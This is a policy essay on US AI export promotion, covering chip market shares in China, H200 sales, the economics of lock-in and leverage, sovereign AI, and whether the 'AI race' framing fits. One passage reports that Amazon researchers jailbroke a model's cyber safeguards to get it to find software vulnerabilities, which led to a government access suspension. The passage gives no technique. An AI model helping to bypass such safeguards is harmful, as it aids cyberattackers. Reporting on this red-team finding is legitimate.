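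But small buyers rarely write this kind of software themselves. They download a model and run it on the chips its developer prepared it for. So in most countries, lock-in to a chip depends largely on which chips a few foreign model developers, many of them Chinese, choose to support.

### American and Chinese shares, layer by layer

The most detailed recent figures for chips cover China's market. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports estimates from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei, a telecoms company and China's leading AI chipmaker, shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit had 7 percent of the market, and three smaller Chinese firms had between 3 and 5 percent each. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia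 still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) puts the Chinese suppliers' combined share above half.

Those shares are based on the number of chips sold, and chips differ greatly in computing power. IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's 34 percent or whether they included its most advanced ones, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). China could be buying most of its chips at home while still getting most of its computing power from Nvidia. The figures are also hard to reconcile with Huang's statement in October 2025 that Nvidia's share was zero, reported by Ma (2025) in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*. If he was right, the share has risen since.

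Outside China, American chips still face little Chinese competition. The America First Policy Institute explains that Chinese factories make so few AI chips that each one exported leaves one fewer for Chinese users.

Overseas data centres are harder to assign to a country. The institute describes a $2.5 billion data centre in Malaysia with 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200. It could be counted as Malaysian by location or American by hardware, but ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses its computing power. In Indonesia, another Chinese company bought access to 2,304 Blackwells.

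Chinese suppliers have made the most progress abroad in AI models. The institute cites estimates that Chinese open-weight models have reached "as much as 30% penetration" in the United States, though that is an upper figure. It also reports that Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, began installing models from DeepSeek and Alibaba on its phones in 2025. It concludes that over 40 percent of African smartphone users now have a Chinese model as their default. That probably overstates use, because older phones may lack the models and many owners ignore preinstalled ones.

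Downloads of open-weight models are an even looser measure, because one download may serve a million patients and another may never be used. A download also brings the developer no income by itself, and the user can replace the model with an American one the following week. Chinese models can therefore spread widely without creating much lock-in, unless developers begin to build tools and chips around them.

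### Selling advanced chips to China

China is the hardest case for the lock-in argument because it is both a customer and a rival. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, after blocking them earlier that year. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that the sales would help stop Huawei from taking a bigger share of the world market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of getting China "addicted" to American technology. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* asked how addicted China would be willing to become.

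Huang gave the fullest version of the case in the interview with Patel. Half of the world's AI developers are in China, Huang said, and what they build on American chips runs best on American chips. Their open-weight models then carry that advantage to Africa, the Middle East and elsewhere. Huang most feared that a new DeepSeek model would appear first on Huawei's hardware, because buyers abroad would then find that Huawei's chips worked best out of the box. Huang added that export controls could not deprive China of compute anyway, because China has abundant electricity and can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them.

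Patel replied that any additional compute helps a Chinese laboratory train a better model and run more copies of it. Patel cited estimates that China could produce only about a tenth as much compute as the United States, and complaints by Chinese AI founders that the shortage was holding them back. Even a temporary American lead could be valuable, for example by giving American companies time to fix flaws in their software before a Chinese model could find them. Patel also doubted that sales create lock-in, since Chinese companies built successful rivals to Tesla and Apple even though both sold excellent products in China.

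Huang answered that a driver can change brands in a day, whereas programmers stay with a family of processors for decades. Patel then raised the main difficulty, which is that Huang claimed both that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips are much better and that selling them would do no harm because China could manage equally well without them. Huang saw no contradiction, since people who cannot get the better product take whatever is available. Zvi Mowshowitz made a complaint similar to Patel's in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*.

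That explains why Huawei's sales rise when Nvidia's fall, but it does not remove the problem. The better Nvidia's chips are, the more reason Chinese developers have to stay with them, and the more compute each sale gives China. If Huawei's chips were nearly as good, a sale would do little of either. A policy of selling only older chips therefore reduces the benefit of lock-in along with the compute China gains.

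Later events supported the sceptics on one point. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China. Within days Sacks said that China was "rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). In the fuller version from Advisor Perspectives (2025), Sacks said this was because China wanted semiconductor independence. Washington later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing decided how many chips could enter.

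*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first H200s arrived only in August 2026 and that the companies had to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China. By early November, about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is nearly as many AI chips as Nvidia had shipped to China in the first half of the year. Officials had reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should favour Chinese chips for running models.

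On November 17 Nvidia disclosed that it had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the previous quarter and had stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, gave no reason for the halt, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Chinese companies themselves still wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia product, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. So Huang was right that many Chinese developers prefer Nvidia, but a government can overrule its companies' preferences and make them bear the cost of switching. In the table above, a ban on American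 chips would cost the chip customer $25 million. But once the customer had spent the $30 million to switch and its engineers had rewritten the software, going back would cost another $30 million, which would deter it from returning to American chips.

Beijing has also let in some American chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but has tried to reserve the everyday running of models for domestic suppliers. This gives China useful compute and leaves Huawei a large market in which to improve. *Implications of H20 Sale Resumption to China* (2025), from India's Takshashila Institution, predicted something similar, arguing that sales would buy China time to replace American technology and give American companies some respite.

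Supporters of sales can still argue that Washington allowed them too late. Huawei grew quickly while American controls were limiting Nvidia's supply, and IDC's figures for early 2026 predate the first H200 deliveries, so they don't measure the effect of open sales. Freer sales before 2022 left Nvidia with 95 percent of the market, by Huang's count. To regain that share, Nvidia would need Beijing to allow the purchases, and so far Beijing has approved only small amounts.

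The case for exporting to other countries does not depend on this dispute. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes two broad options for Washington. One is to sell China somewhat older technology in the hope of deepening its dependence. The other is to tighten controls, confine Huawei largely to its home market and lock in American infrastructure everywhere else.

### Whether a Chinese model on American chips is a win

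Advocates of exports disagree about what counts as success. Huang regarded a Chinese model that runs best on Nvidia's chips as good news, because it brings more developers and customers to American hardware. The America First Policy Institute treats the Chinese models on African phones as a serious setback, without considering which chips they run on.

In some cases, the flow of money supports Huang's view. Suppose the health ministry runs a free Chinese model on $60 million of American chips. The Chinese developer may earn nothing, while payment for the chips goes to Nvidia, its manufacturer in Taiwan and its American shareholders. The ministry will also have a reason to buy from Nvidia again. But the American model developer has lost a customer, and Chinese developers learn more from the ministry's experience than American ones do.

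The ranking of the layers can reverse when the concern is security. Patel asked Huang what would happen if a Chinese model running on Nvidia's chips were the first to find the weaknesses in American software, and Huang agreed that this would not be good. His broader complaint was that controls sacrifice the chip industry "to benefit another layer of the AI industry", and American model developers do gain when their Chinese competitors lack compute. When Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about chip sales, each can present its own layer's interests as the national interest.

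The US government also takes a share through a 25 percent tariff on eligible chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. On $2.4 billion of sales, the tariff would raise about $600 million if it applied to the full amount. Buyers may gain most from competition. A ministry with credible American and Chinese offers can get a better price from either, but it loses that advantage once one side has locked it in.

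### The case for acting early

*Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, makes the most careful argument for speed. Leicht expects China eventually to offer a heavily subsidised AI stack, but only after limits on Chinese chip production have delayed it for a few years. The United States can use that time to win customers before they have an alternative. More use would bring more income and experience, which would improve American products and attract more users. Leicht calls this a flywheel, and it is the same effect as Arthur's increasing returns.

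Leicht thinks speed alone would not be enough, because many governments do not yet know what they need. Some want to train frontier models with far too few chips, and others think that occasional access to a foreign model will do. If an American company sells them what they ask for today, the product could be useless in three years. Such a sale creates no lock-in, and a well-known failure would make a later Chinese bid look better. Leicht therefore wants officials to help buyers understand their future needs, and suggests leaving the application layer out of export packages so that customers can adapt the rest. Commerce's original rules required all five layers.

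The America First Policy Institute also wants early exports, but on a larger scale. It proposes reserving up to a quarter of the lending and investment capacity of the two main federal lenders, about $75 billion, for AI exports. To constrain China's production for longer, it also wants the United States and its allies to stop selling China the machines that use deep ultraviolet light to print circuits on chips. Chinese companies have used these machines to make their most advanced AI chips. If the ban worked, American exporters would have more time and less justification for rushing contracts.

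The case for speed assumes that Chinese chips will remain scarce for some years, that early customers will stay, and that Washington can predict what those customers will need. The evidence for scarcity is fairly good. Huawei's output is growing fast, but Chinese companies were still paying triple the earlier price for H200 servers in October 2026, which suggests that Chinese factories had few chips to spare for export.

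There is no such delay for models. Anyone can already download a capable Chinese model, so American exporters cannot arrive first. Early sales would also do less to tip that market. In the table, each other user of a model adds a benefit of only $0.01 million, so an American lead would have to pass 500 users, rather than the 50 for chips, before buyers who lean Chinese would choose American. Reaching that lead through discounts would cost about $1.25 billion, roughly ten times as much as for chips.

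Shortly before the exports programme began, Leicht thought that only a couple of years remained. More than a year then passed before Commerce designated the first packages. A customer that signs a five-year contract in 2027 will choose again in 2032, when Chinese suppliers will probably be bidding too, on Leicht's timetable.

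## Dependence: the security case and why buyers hedge

Advocates of export promotion expect income from foreign customers who cannot easily switch suppliers. They also expect the American government to gain influence over those customers and to keep China from gaining it.

The classic account of how trade produces power is *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) by the economist Albert Hirschman. It describes two effects. The supply effect is that imports give a country more of the goods it would need in a war. The influence effect is that a country gains power over trading partners that would suffer if it stopped trading with them. Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria made up less than 2 percent of Germany's, so a break would have hurt Bulgaria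 far more than it hurt Germany.

The supply effect of AI exports mainly benefits the buyer. A country that imports advanced chips gains computing power that its army or intelligence services could also use, so the seller has reason to care who buys them. The United States hopes to benefit from the influence effect.

A large economy does not guarantee influence through trade. The economists David Yang and Ernest Liu recently tested Hirschman's predictions and found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest (Harvard Gazette, *When global trade is about more than money*, 2025). Their measure covers trade in general, and AI could be an exception because American suppliers are so far ahead in chips.

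### Watching customers and cutting them off

Hirschman wrote mostly about pairs of countries, while *Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at networks. Companies that want efficiency tend to build networks in which most of the traffic passes through a few hubs, and increasing returns then keep those hubs in place. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information about everyone who passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

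A government that owns the hub also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders about how the hub is used. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both watch banks and disconnect them from SWIFT, the network that banks use to arrange transfers. Farrell and Newman concluded that on the internet, the United States could watch but had no domestic institutions that could require companies to cut other countries off.

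A cloud service is much more like such a hub than a shipment of chips is. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made this comparison in its advice to the Commerce Department on the exports programme. If the health ministry from the earlier examples buys its own servers, the American supplier no longer sees who uses them or for what once they cross the border. The ministry decides whether to rent spare capacity to a stranger.

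If the ministry rents computing power from an American cloud company instead, the company can see roughly how much the ministry uses and in what pattern. It can also check each customer's identity, as banks do, and close an account. IFP therefore wants the programme to favour American-run cloud services in countries that are not close allies. It adds that these services are quicker to set up and harder for Chinese companies to displace, since a rival would have to match the software as well as the chips.

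The difference between selling chips and selling cloud access is one of degree. A Chinese company can rent computing power through an intermediary without possessing any chips, a gap that the November 2026 licensing rule was meant to narrow. Hardware sellers also keep some leverage, because servers wear out and buyers will want newer ones, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips can report their location. But a chip seller's leverage is mostly over the customer's next purchase, while a cloud company has leverage over the work the customer is doing now.

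Open-weight models offer almost none. After the ministry has downloaded one, no hub stands between the ministry and the model.

### When a threat would work

Leverage exists when the buyer would lose a lot from a cut-off, the available substitutes are poor and the seller would lose little by carrying out the threat. Suppose the ministry rents its tuberculosis-screening service from an American cloud company, and the service is worth $1 million a week to it. The best substitute, a Chinese open-weight model on local servers, is worth $0.8 million a week. If the American service stopped without warning, the ministry would need 13 weeks and $3 million to get the substitute working. Its losses over the first year would be:

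- $13 million for 13 weeks with no service
- $7.8 million for 39 weeks with a weaker service, at $0.2 million a week
- $3 million for the changeover.

That comes to $23.8 million. If Washington asked the ministry to remove Chinese networking equipment at a cost of $15 million, the ministry would do better to comply, provided it believed the threat. It would refuse a demand that cost $30 million.

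Whether the ministry believes the threat depends partly on how much a cut-off would cost the American side. Suppose the cloud company earns $5 million a year from the ministry and the same from each of 100 other foreign customers. If cutting off the ministry scared away five of the others, the company would lose $30 million a year in total. But the government would make the decision and the company would bear the loss, so officials might go ahead where the company never would.

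A ministry that foresees this can keep a tested open-weight model on standby. This might cost $1 million a year, including all the changeover work, and shorten the gap in service to one week. A cut-off would then cost the ministry $11.2 million instead of $23.8 million, and the ministry would refuse to remove the networking equipment. Because the standby model would save $12.6 million in a cut-off, it is worth paying for if the ministry puts the chance of one above about 8 percent a year.

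The central objection to the security case is that leverage a buyer can foresee gives the buyer a reason to leave, or at least to keep a way out. Each time Washington uses its leverage, other buyers see a greater risk that it will be used against them.

Hirschman came to a similar view. In *Beyond asymmetry* (Hirschman, 2009), an essay from 1978 published online in 2009, he criticised his earlier work for stopping at the imbalance between large and small countries. He argued that the smaller country cares more about the relationship and may work harder to escape it than the larger one works to prevent this. Farrell and Newman also mention the danger of overuse and how targeted states respond.

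Defenders of the security case can point out that $11.2 million is still considerable leverage. Almost all of the remaining loss comes from the substitute being worse, which preparation cannot change. If the substitute were 98 percent as good as the American service, a prepared ministry would lose only about $2 million. Washington's long-run leverage therefore depends more on American AI staying clearly better than on switching being difficult.

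### The Fable 5 restriction

In June 2026 foreign customers saw how quickly Washington could cut them off, although it was not trying to coerce any of them.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping cyberattackers, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities.

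According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company on June 12 to block access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

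The two sides disagree about whether the order was necessary. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same ones. If so, the order denied foreigners something they could get from China. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who described the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that another official blamed the company's response to the problem.

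Commerce could act so fast because it used an "is informed" letter, which lets it notify a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes applying export controls to AI models and to providing access to them as unprecedented.

The legal basis was uncertain. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in a few countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Users receive Fable's answers but not its weights, so it is debatable whether Anthropic exports anything.

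On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the legal authority and criteria behind the order, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same abilities (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026, from Rep. Liccardo's office). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. This means that one department could end a foreign buyer's access to a model within hours and without notice. At least for a while, Washington had found the kind of legal tool that Farrell and Newman thought it lacked for the internet.

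The restriction lasted less than three weeks. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

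People in the industry thought the order had hurt the exports programme. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that if the government was willing to withdraw America's best models from all foreign use, its decision-makers no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme. An unnamed industry source said customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy thought the order could be a one-off and that joining the programme still had the same benefits. But he said companies would need a plan for losing a layer of their package. A White House spokesman defended the order as part of balancing innovation with national security.

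Cameron Kerry saw something similar as acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked files about American surveillance. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalls that President Obama reassured Americans that the surveillance did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. European customers looked for local data centres and suppliers. The European Union's top court has since struck down two arrangements for transferring data to the United States.

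The Snowden case also shows how slowly buyers leave. According to IFP, American companies still lead the European cloud market after more than a decade of distrust. European governments wanted an alternative but had no equally good one to buy. Customers can replace an AI model more easily than a cloud provider, so they may switch faster this time.

Evidence of lost sales is thin so far, and companies still submitted 78 applications to the exports programme by the June 30 deadline. Officials said that was more than expected, while former Commerce officials told Politico it was far fewer than expected, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). The applicants were sellers, so their interest is weak evidence of what foreign buyers will do.

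### Sovereign AI in practice

Many governments are hedging through what they call sovereign AI, an effort to keep control over the AI their countries rely on. Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 such projects. These projects take time to plan and fund, so the June order cannot have caused many of them, but it gave their supporters an example to cite.

The term covers different things. IFP notes that some governments want data centres on their own soil and under their own laws, others want a domestic cloud company, and a few care about the nationality of the chip supplier. These choices protect the health ministry against different dangers. A data centre in the capital puts patients' records under national law, but an American company that runs it can still stop the service. A local operator removes that danger but still has to buy American chips when the old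 ones wear out. The ministry can keep working whatever Washington does if it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, though it would have to handle updates and repairs itself.

Kerry and colleagues at Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies found that even the United States and China depend on others for parts of the AI stack. No country can control all of it, so each government has to decide which dependencies to accept.

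Europe is having that argument now, and is hedging while it stays inside the American system. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's executive vice president for tech sovereignty, called the loss of Fable and Mythos "another wake-up call". In the same month, Germany and the EU joined Pax Silica, the American partnership on AI supply chains.

GPPi, a Berlin think tank, tells European governments that the exports programme may be either an improvised response to popular Chinese models, from an administration divided over how to treat foreign partners, or an aggressive tool of trade policy. In the second case, Washington could, for example, grant access to restricted chips or models only to countries that also buy American technology for the other layers of the AI stack. GPPi suspects the truth lies in between and expects any American government with a technological lead to use access as both an incentive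 and a threat.

GPPi recommends that Europe choose the layers where it can be strong, find partners for others, and accept dependence in the rest. Suppliers that are neither American nor Chinese would give Europe more freedom, but they would cost more and, for now, lag behind. GPPi also says European companies such as Nokia, Ericsson, SAP and Siemens could join American export teams to reach new markets. If Europe supplied essential parts of the packages, it would have some leverage of its own.

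Swing states have a different problem, because many already depend on both powers. Indonesia relies on the United States for security and on Chinese investment for much of its infrastructure, including telecoms and undersea cables. Brazil has moved closer to China on AI while criticising the United States. IFP says Nigeria, like these two, has strong reasons to hedge, and it may do so without a government decision, since Chinese models already come installed on popular phones there. All three countries gain when both powers compete to supply them. The November 2026 licence requirements cover Brazil and Indonesia, which gives both another reason not to rely on American chips alone.

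IFP nevertheless wants Washington to concentrate on such countries. It chose nine priorities, all with economies above $150 billion, more than 50 million people and heavy use of Chinese technology, and excluded close allies and adversaries. It also warns that talk of American "dominance" puts these governments off. In Just Security, Winter-Levy and Tawil feared that the programme would do little to attract the governments it was meant to win over.

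A wary government can also buy American AI but avoid using it for anything important. Suppose the ministry used the screening service only in a few pilot clinics, where it was worth $50,000 a week. The sale would still count in the export figures, but threatening to cut off the service would give the United States hardly any leverage.

Weak demand can be a simpler obstacle. In May 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya, backed by the American and Kenyan governments and partly meant to display American leadership in African AI infrastructure. By September 2025 construction had reportedly not begun, in part because too few customers wanted the computing power. The Kenyan government was supposed to be one of those customers. An unbuilt data centre gives Washington no leverage, and Chinese suppliers can cite it as evidence that the United States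 does not keep its promises.

IFP suggests starting smaller, with cloud services from nearby countries or self-contained "AI in a box" machines. Chinese companies already sell such boxes, and Huawei and iFlytek advertise nearly 70 foreign destinations for theirs. Each contains 16 chips, so selling one to every destination would take about 1,120 chips, a trivial number compared with a large data centre. But a box that works offline appeals to buyers who fear being cut off, because neither Beijing nor Washington can easily disable it remotely.

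### Diverted chips and computing power in the Gulf

Exports can also damage American security directly if chips sold to one country end up in another. IFP describes Malaysia and Indonesia as known transshipment points for chips bound for China.

An export programme with very little leakage could still do a lot for China. IFP estimates that American suppliers produced about 11 million AI chips in 2025, while estimates of China's own output range from 200,000 to 805,000. If smugglers moved 100,000 American chips to China in a year, less than 1 percent of American production would give China the equivalent of between 12 and 50 percent of its own, and more in computing power if the American chips were better.

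IFP proposes that any package with a large amount of advanced computing power should come with customer checks, records of where the chips are, limits on resale and a right for American officials to inspect. Chips sent to high-risk destinations would also have to verify their location. IFP would leave small sales nearly free of restrictions so that poorer countries can start quickly. That is sensible if officials watch for many small orders that add up to a large one.

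These safeguards take away some of the buyer's independence, which makes the buyer harder to reassure. A government that worries about American surveillance will be uneasy about chips that report their location to an American company.

In the Gulf, the worry is more about how much computing power would sit in a few places than about smuggling. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States announced large AI agreements with Gulf governments, after about a year of intensive talks with the United Arab Emirates. The agreements included a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, five times the size of the Kenyan project. The Qatar agreement of November 2026 added as many as 300,000 chips, with American companies running the data centres for two-thirds of them.

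The Gulf states offer AI companies the money, electricity and quick government approvals they need. Hirschman's supply effect applies to both sides here, because American companies gain capacity they would struggle to build as fast at home.

The influence effect could then work in both directions too. Suppose an American company kept a tenth of its computing power in one Gulf state at a time when chips were scarce. Losing that capacity would hurt the company immediately, and replacing it might take a year or more. The host could seize the data center, or apply pressure quietly by delaying permits or raising the price of electricity. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have reduced this risk by capping the share of a company's computing power in any one such country at 7 percent. A large cluster would also be a better target for thieves of model weights and would expose a lot of capacity to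 a single regional war.

However, a host country that seized a data centre would soon need spare parts, software updates and newer chips from the companies it had taken it from, and it would lose its foreign customers. Seizure therefore makes little sense except in a serious crisis. American operators also reduce the risks of theft and diversion, so the chips they are due to run in Qatar are less risky than those meant for Qatar's own AI company. They do not reduce the risk of having too much computing capacity in one place, which has to be addressed by building elsewhere.

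### Reassuring buyers

Defenders of the security case think buyers can get AI without becoming dependent, and that American suppliers can remove buyers' worst fears and still keep the business. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Asia-Pacific officials in August 2025 that the United States wanted them to have AI sovereignty and data privacy.

IFP would start with local hosting. Only 33 countries had any public cloud computing for AI on their soil in mid-2025, so a data centre at home would give most governments more control. IFP would also use confidential computing, in which the chip protects data even while processing it. The ministry could then have patients' X-rays analysed on an American company's servers without the company being able to see them. IFP also suggests giving buyers the tools to test American models against their own laws and common safety standards.

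Each measure answers a particular fear and leaves Washington with a particular power:

| Measure | Fear it answers | What Washington could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Local data centre with an American operator | Sensitive data abroad | Order the operator to stop the service |
| Confidential computing | Spying through the operator | Order the operator to stop the service |
| Promise of notice before a cut-off | Sudden loss of service | End the service after the notice period |
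| Open-weight model on the buyer's own servers | Any loss of service | Refuse new chips and spare parts |

Confidential computing removes most of the panopticon effect, the ability to see what customers are doing, but keeps the chokepoint, the ability to cut them off. IFP presents this as an advantage because American companies would still control how much computing power each customer gets. The arrangement will be less attractive to a buyer that mainly fears a cut-off.

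A promise about supply matters more to that buyer, and it can also give Washington more leverage. In the earlier example, a promise of 13 weeks' notice would let the ministry switch without a gap in service, and losing the American service would then cost it $13.4 million. A standby model would save only another $3 million, so it would be worth $1 million a year only if the ministry put the chance of a cut-off above a third. If the ministry put the chance at 15 percent, it would buy the standby model only if it had no promise. Washington's leverage would be $11.2 million without the promise and $13.4 million with it.

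The result depends on the figures used and on whether the ministry believes the promise. Believing it is difficult after June 2026. American officials will always want an exception for emergencies, and the government considered the Fable order one. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users at any time, which is close to the opposite of a supply promise.

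A narrower promise would be easier to keep. Washington could guarantee access to models that have been on the market for, say, a year, and remain free to restrict new ones. In June Anthropic's older models kept working, so a hospital using one lost nothing. Such a guarantee would serve most hospitals and ministries well. Because foreign rivals usually catch up with older models, the government would give up little by offering it, but would also have little leverage over those customers.

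Some advocates would settle for that. The America First Policy Institute wants exports to counter China's influence, which only requires Washington to deny Beijing the ability to monitor a country's AI or shut it off. Beijing would find it hard to coerce a Brazil that used American, Chinese and Brazilian AI side by side and could move between them. If countering China's influence is the goal, Washington should want Brazil's hospitals to be able to change suppliers cheaply, and it has less reason to sell them full-stack packages that make changing harder.

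## Race: what the word means and which AI contests fit it

The argument for exporting AI quickly assumes that China wants the same markets and that whichever country wins them first can largely keep the other out. In other words, it assumes a race. A race in the strict sense has:

- a shared goal, which at least two parties are trying to reach
- an end point, after which the contest is over
- a winner's prize, so that the first to arrive takes most of what there is to gain
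- speed as the thing that decides the result
- opposed gains, so that whatever one side wins, the other loses.

The contest to land astronauts on the Moon came close to meeting all five conditions, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan presents it as the model for AI. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reply that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon.

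People can also hurry without being in a race. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Playing chess there is a poor way to win anything. Companies and governments are hurrying to build AI, but whether hurrying serves even their own interests depends on what is rewarded. Grace thinks the difference matters because people use the race to justify placing heavy burdens on others and not trying to persuade rivals to slow down. Both justifications hold only if the incentives are those of a race.

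### How officials would know they had won

David Sacks, then at the White House, gave the most precise definition of winning. In June 2025 he said that the United States would have won if American technology made up about 80 percent of the world's computing power in five years, according to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*. A month later he spoke of American companies having 80 percent of the market and said that 80 percent for Huawei would mean something had gone very wrong, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. His colleague Sriram Krishnan agreed that "the metric is market share". Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, but according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), this is much harder to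 do than to suggest, especially for Chinese systems.

All three answers concern exports but measure different things. A Chinese model running on Nvidia's chips adds to America's share of computing power, but it also adds to China's share of use if officials count tokens by the model's country of origin.

The United States may have already won by the first measure. The Institute for Progress estimates that American suppliers accounted for at least 93 percent of the two countries' AI chip production in 2025. Nobody in Washington declared victory, and doing so would have been odd because a country can lose market share the year after winning it.

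In June 2026, after leaving his post, Sacks measured the race differently. He put the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could destroy it (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). That figure describes the contest to build the most capable model, in which no particular number of months would count as a win.

In a January 2026 strategy memo, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to track how fast they deploy new systems and to get the latest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. Those measures could show whether the department is moving quickly, but not whether it has won the race.

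The official web page for *America's AI Action Plan* adds domestic adoption to the race. It calls for the world's most powerful AI systems and for leadership in applying them, on the grounds that "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth". It sets no level of use that would count as victory. *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (Bolt, 2026) reported in September the president's own version, "Whoever wins AI, wins", which could describe any of these contests.

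*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an article on Rhodium Group's website, says that no government or company has a clear vision of what winning looks like. That claim is slightly unfair to Sacks, who named a number and a date. But he and his colleagues named different contests, and a country could win one while losing another.

### Four contests, five conditions

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, and Jim Mitre made a similar point in July 2025. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, counted at least five AI races with China. Four of them correspond closely to the contests that American officials have in mind:

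| | Most capable model | Military AI | Export market share | Adoption at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| End point | Only if a lead can be decisive | No | No | No |
| Winner's prize | Small so far | Temporary | Some for chips, little for models | No |
| Speed decides | Partly | Partly | For chips, while China's are scarce | Only over decades |
| Opposed gains | Partly | Mostly, but both can lose | In share, not in income | Mostly not |

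The contest to build the best model looks most like a race from inside the laboratories, where the ranking can change from month to month. But being first has not brought a lasting prize. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed rivals that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Sacks still called the contest a race, but he wrote in August 2025 that five American companies were competing hard at the frontier, a situation he described as "Goldilocks". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took this to mean that the fear of one model dominating the others now looked far-fetched.

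In military AI, one side's gain is more clearly the other's loss, since an army's strength matters only relative to its enemies'. Both sides can still end up worse off. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained a significant advantage.

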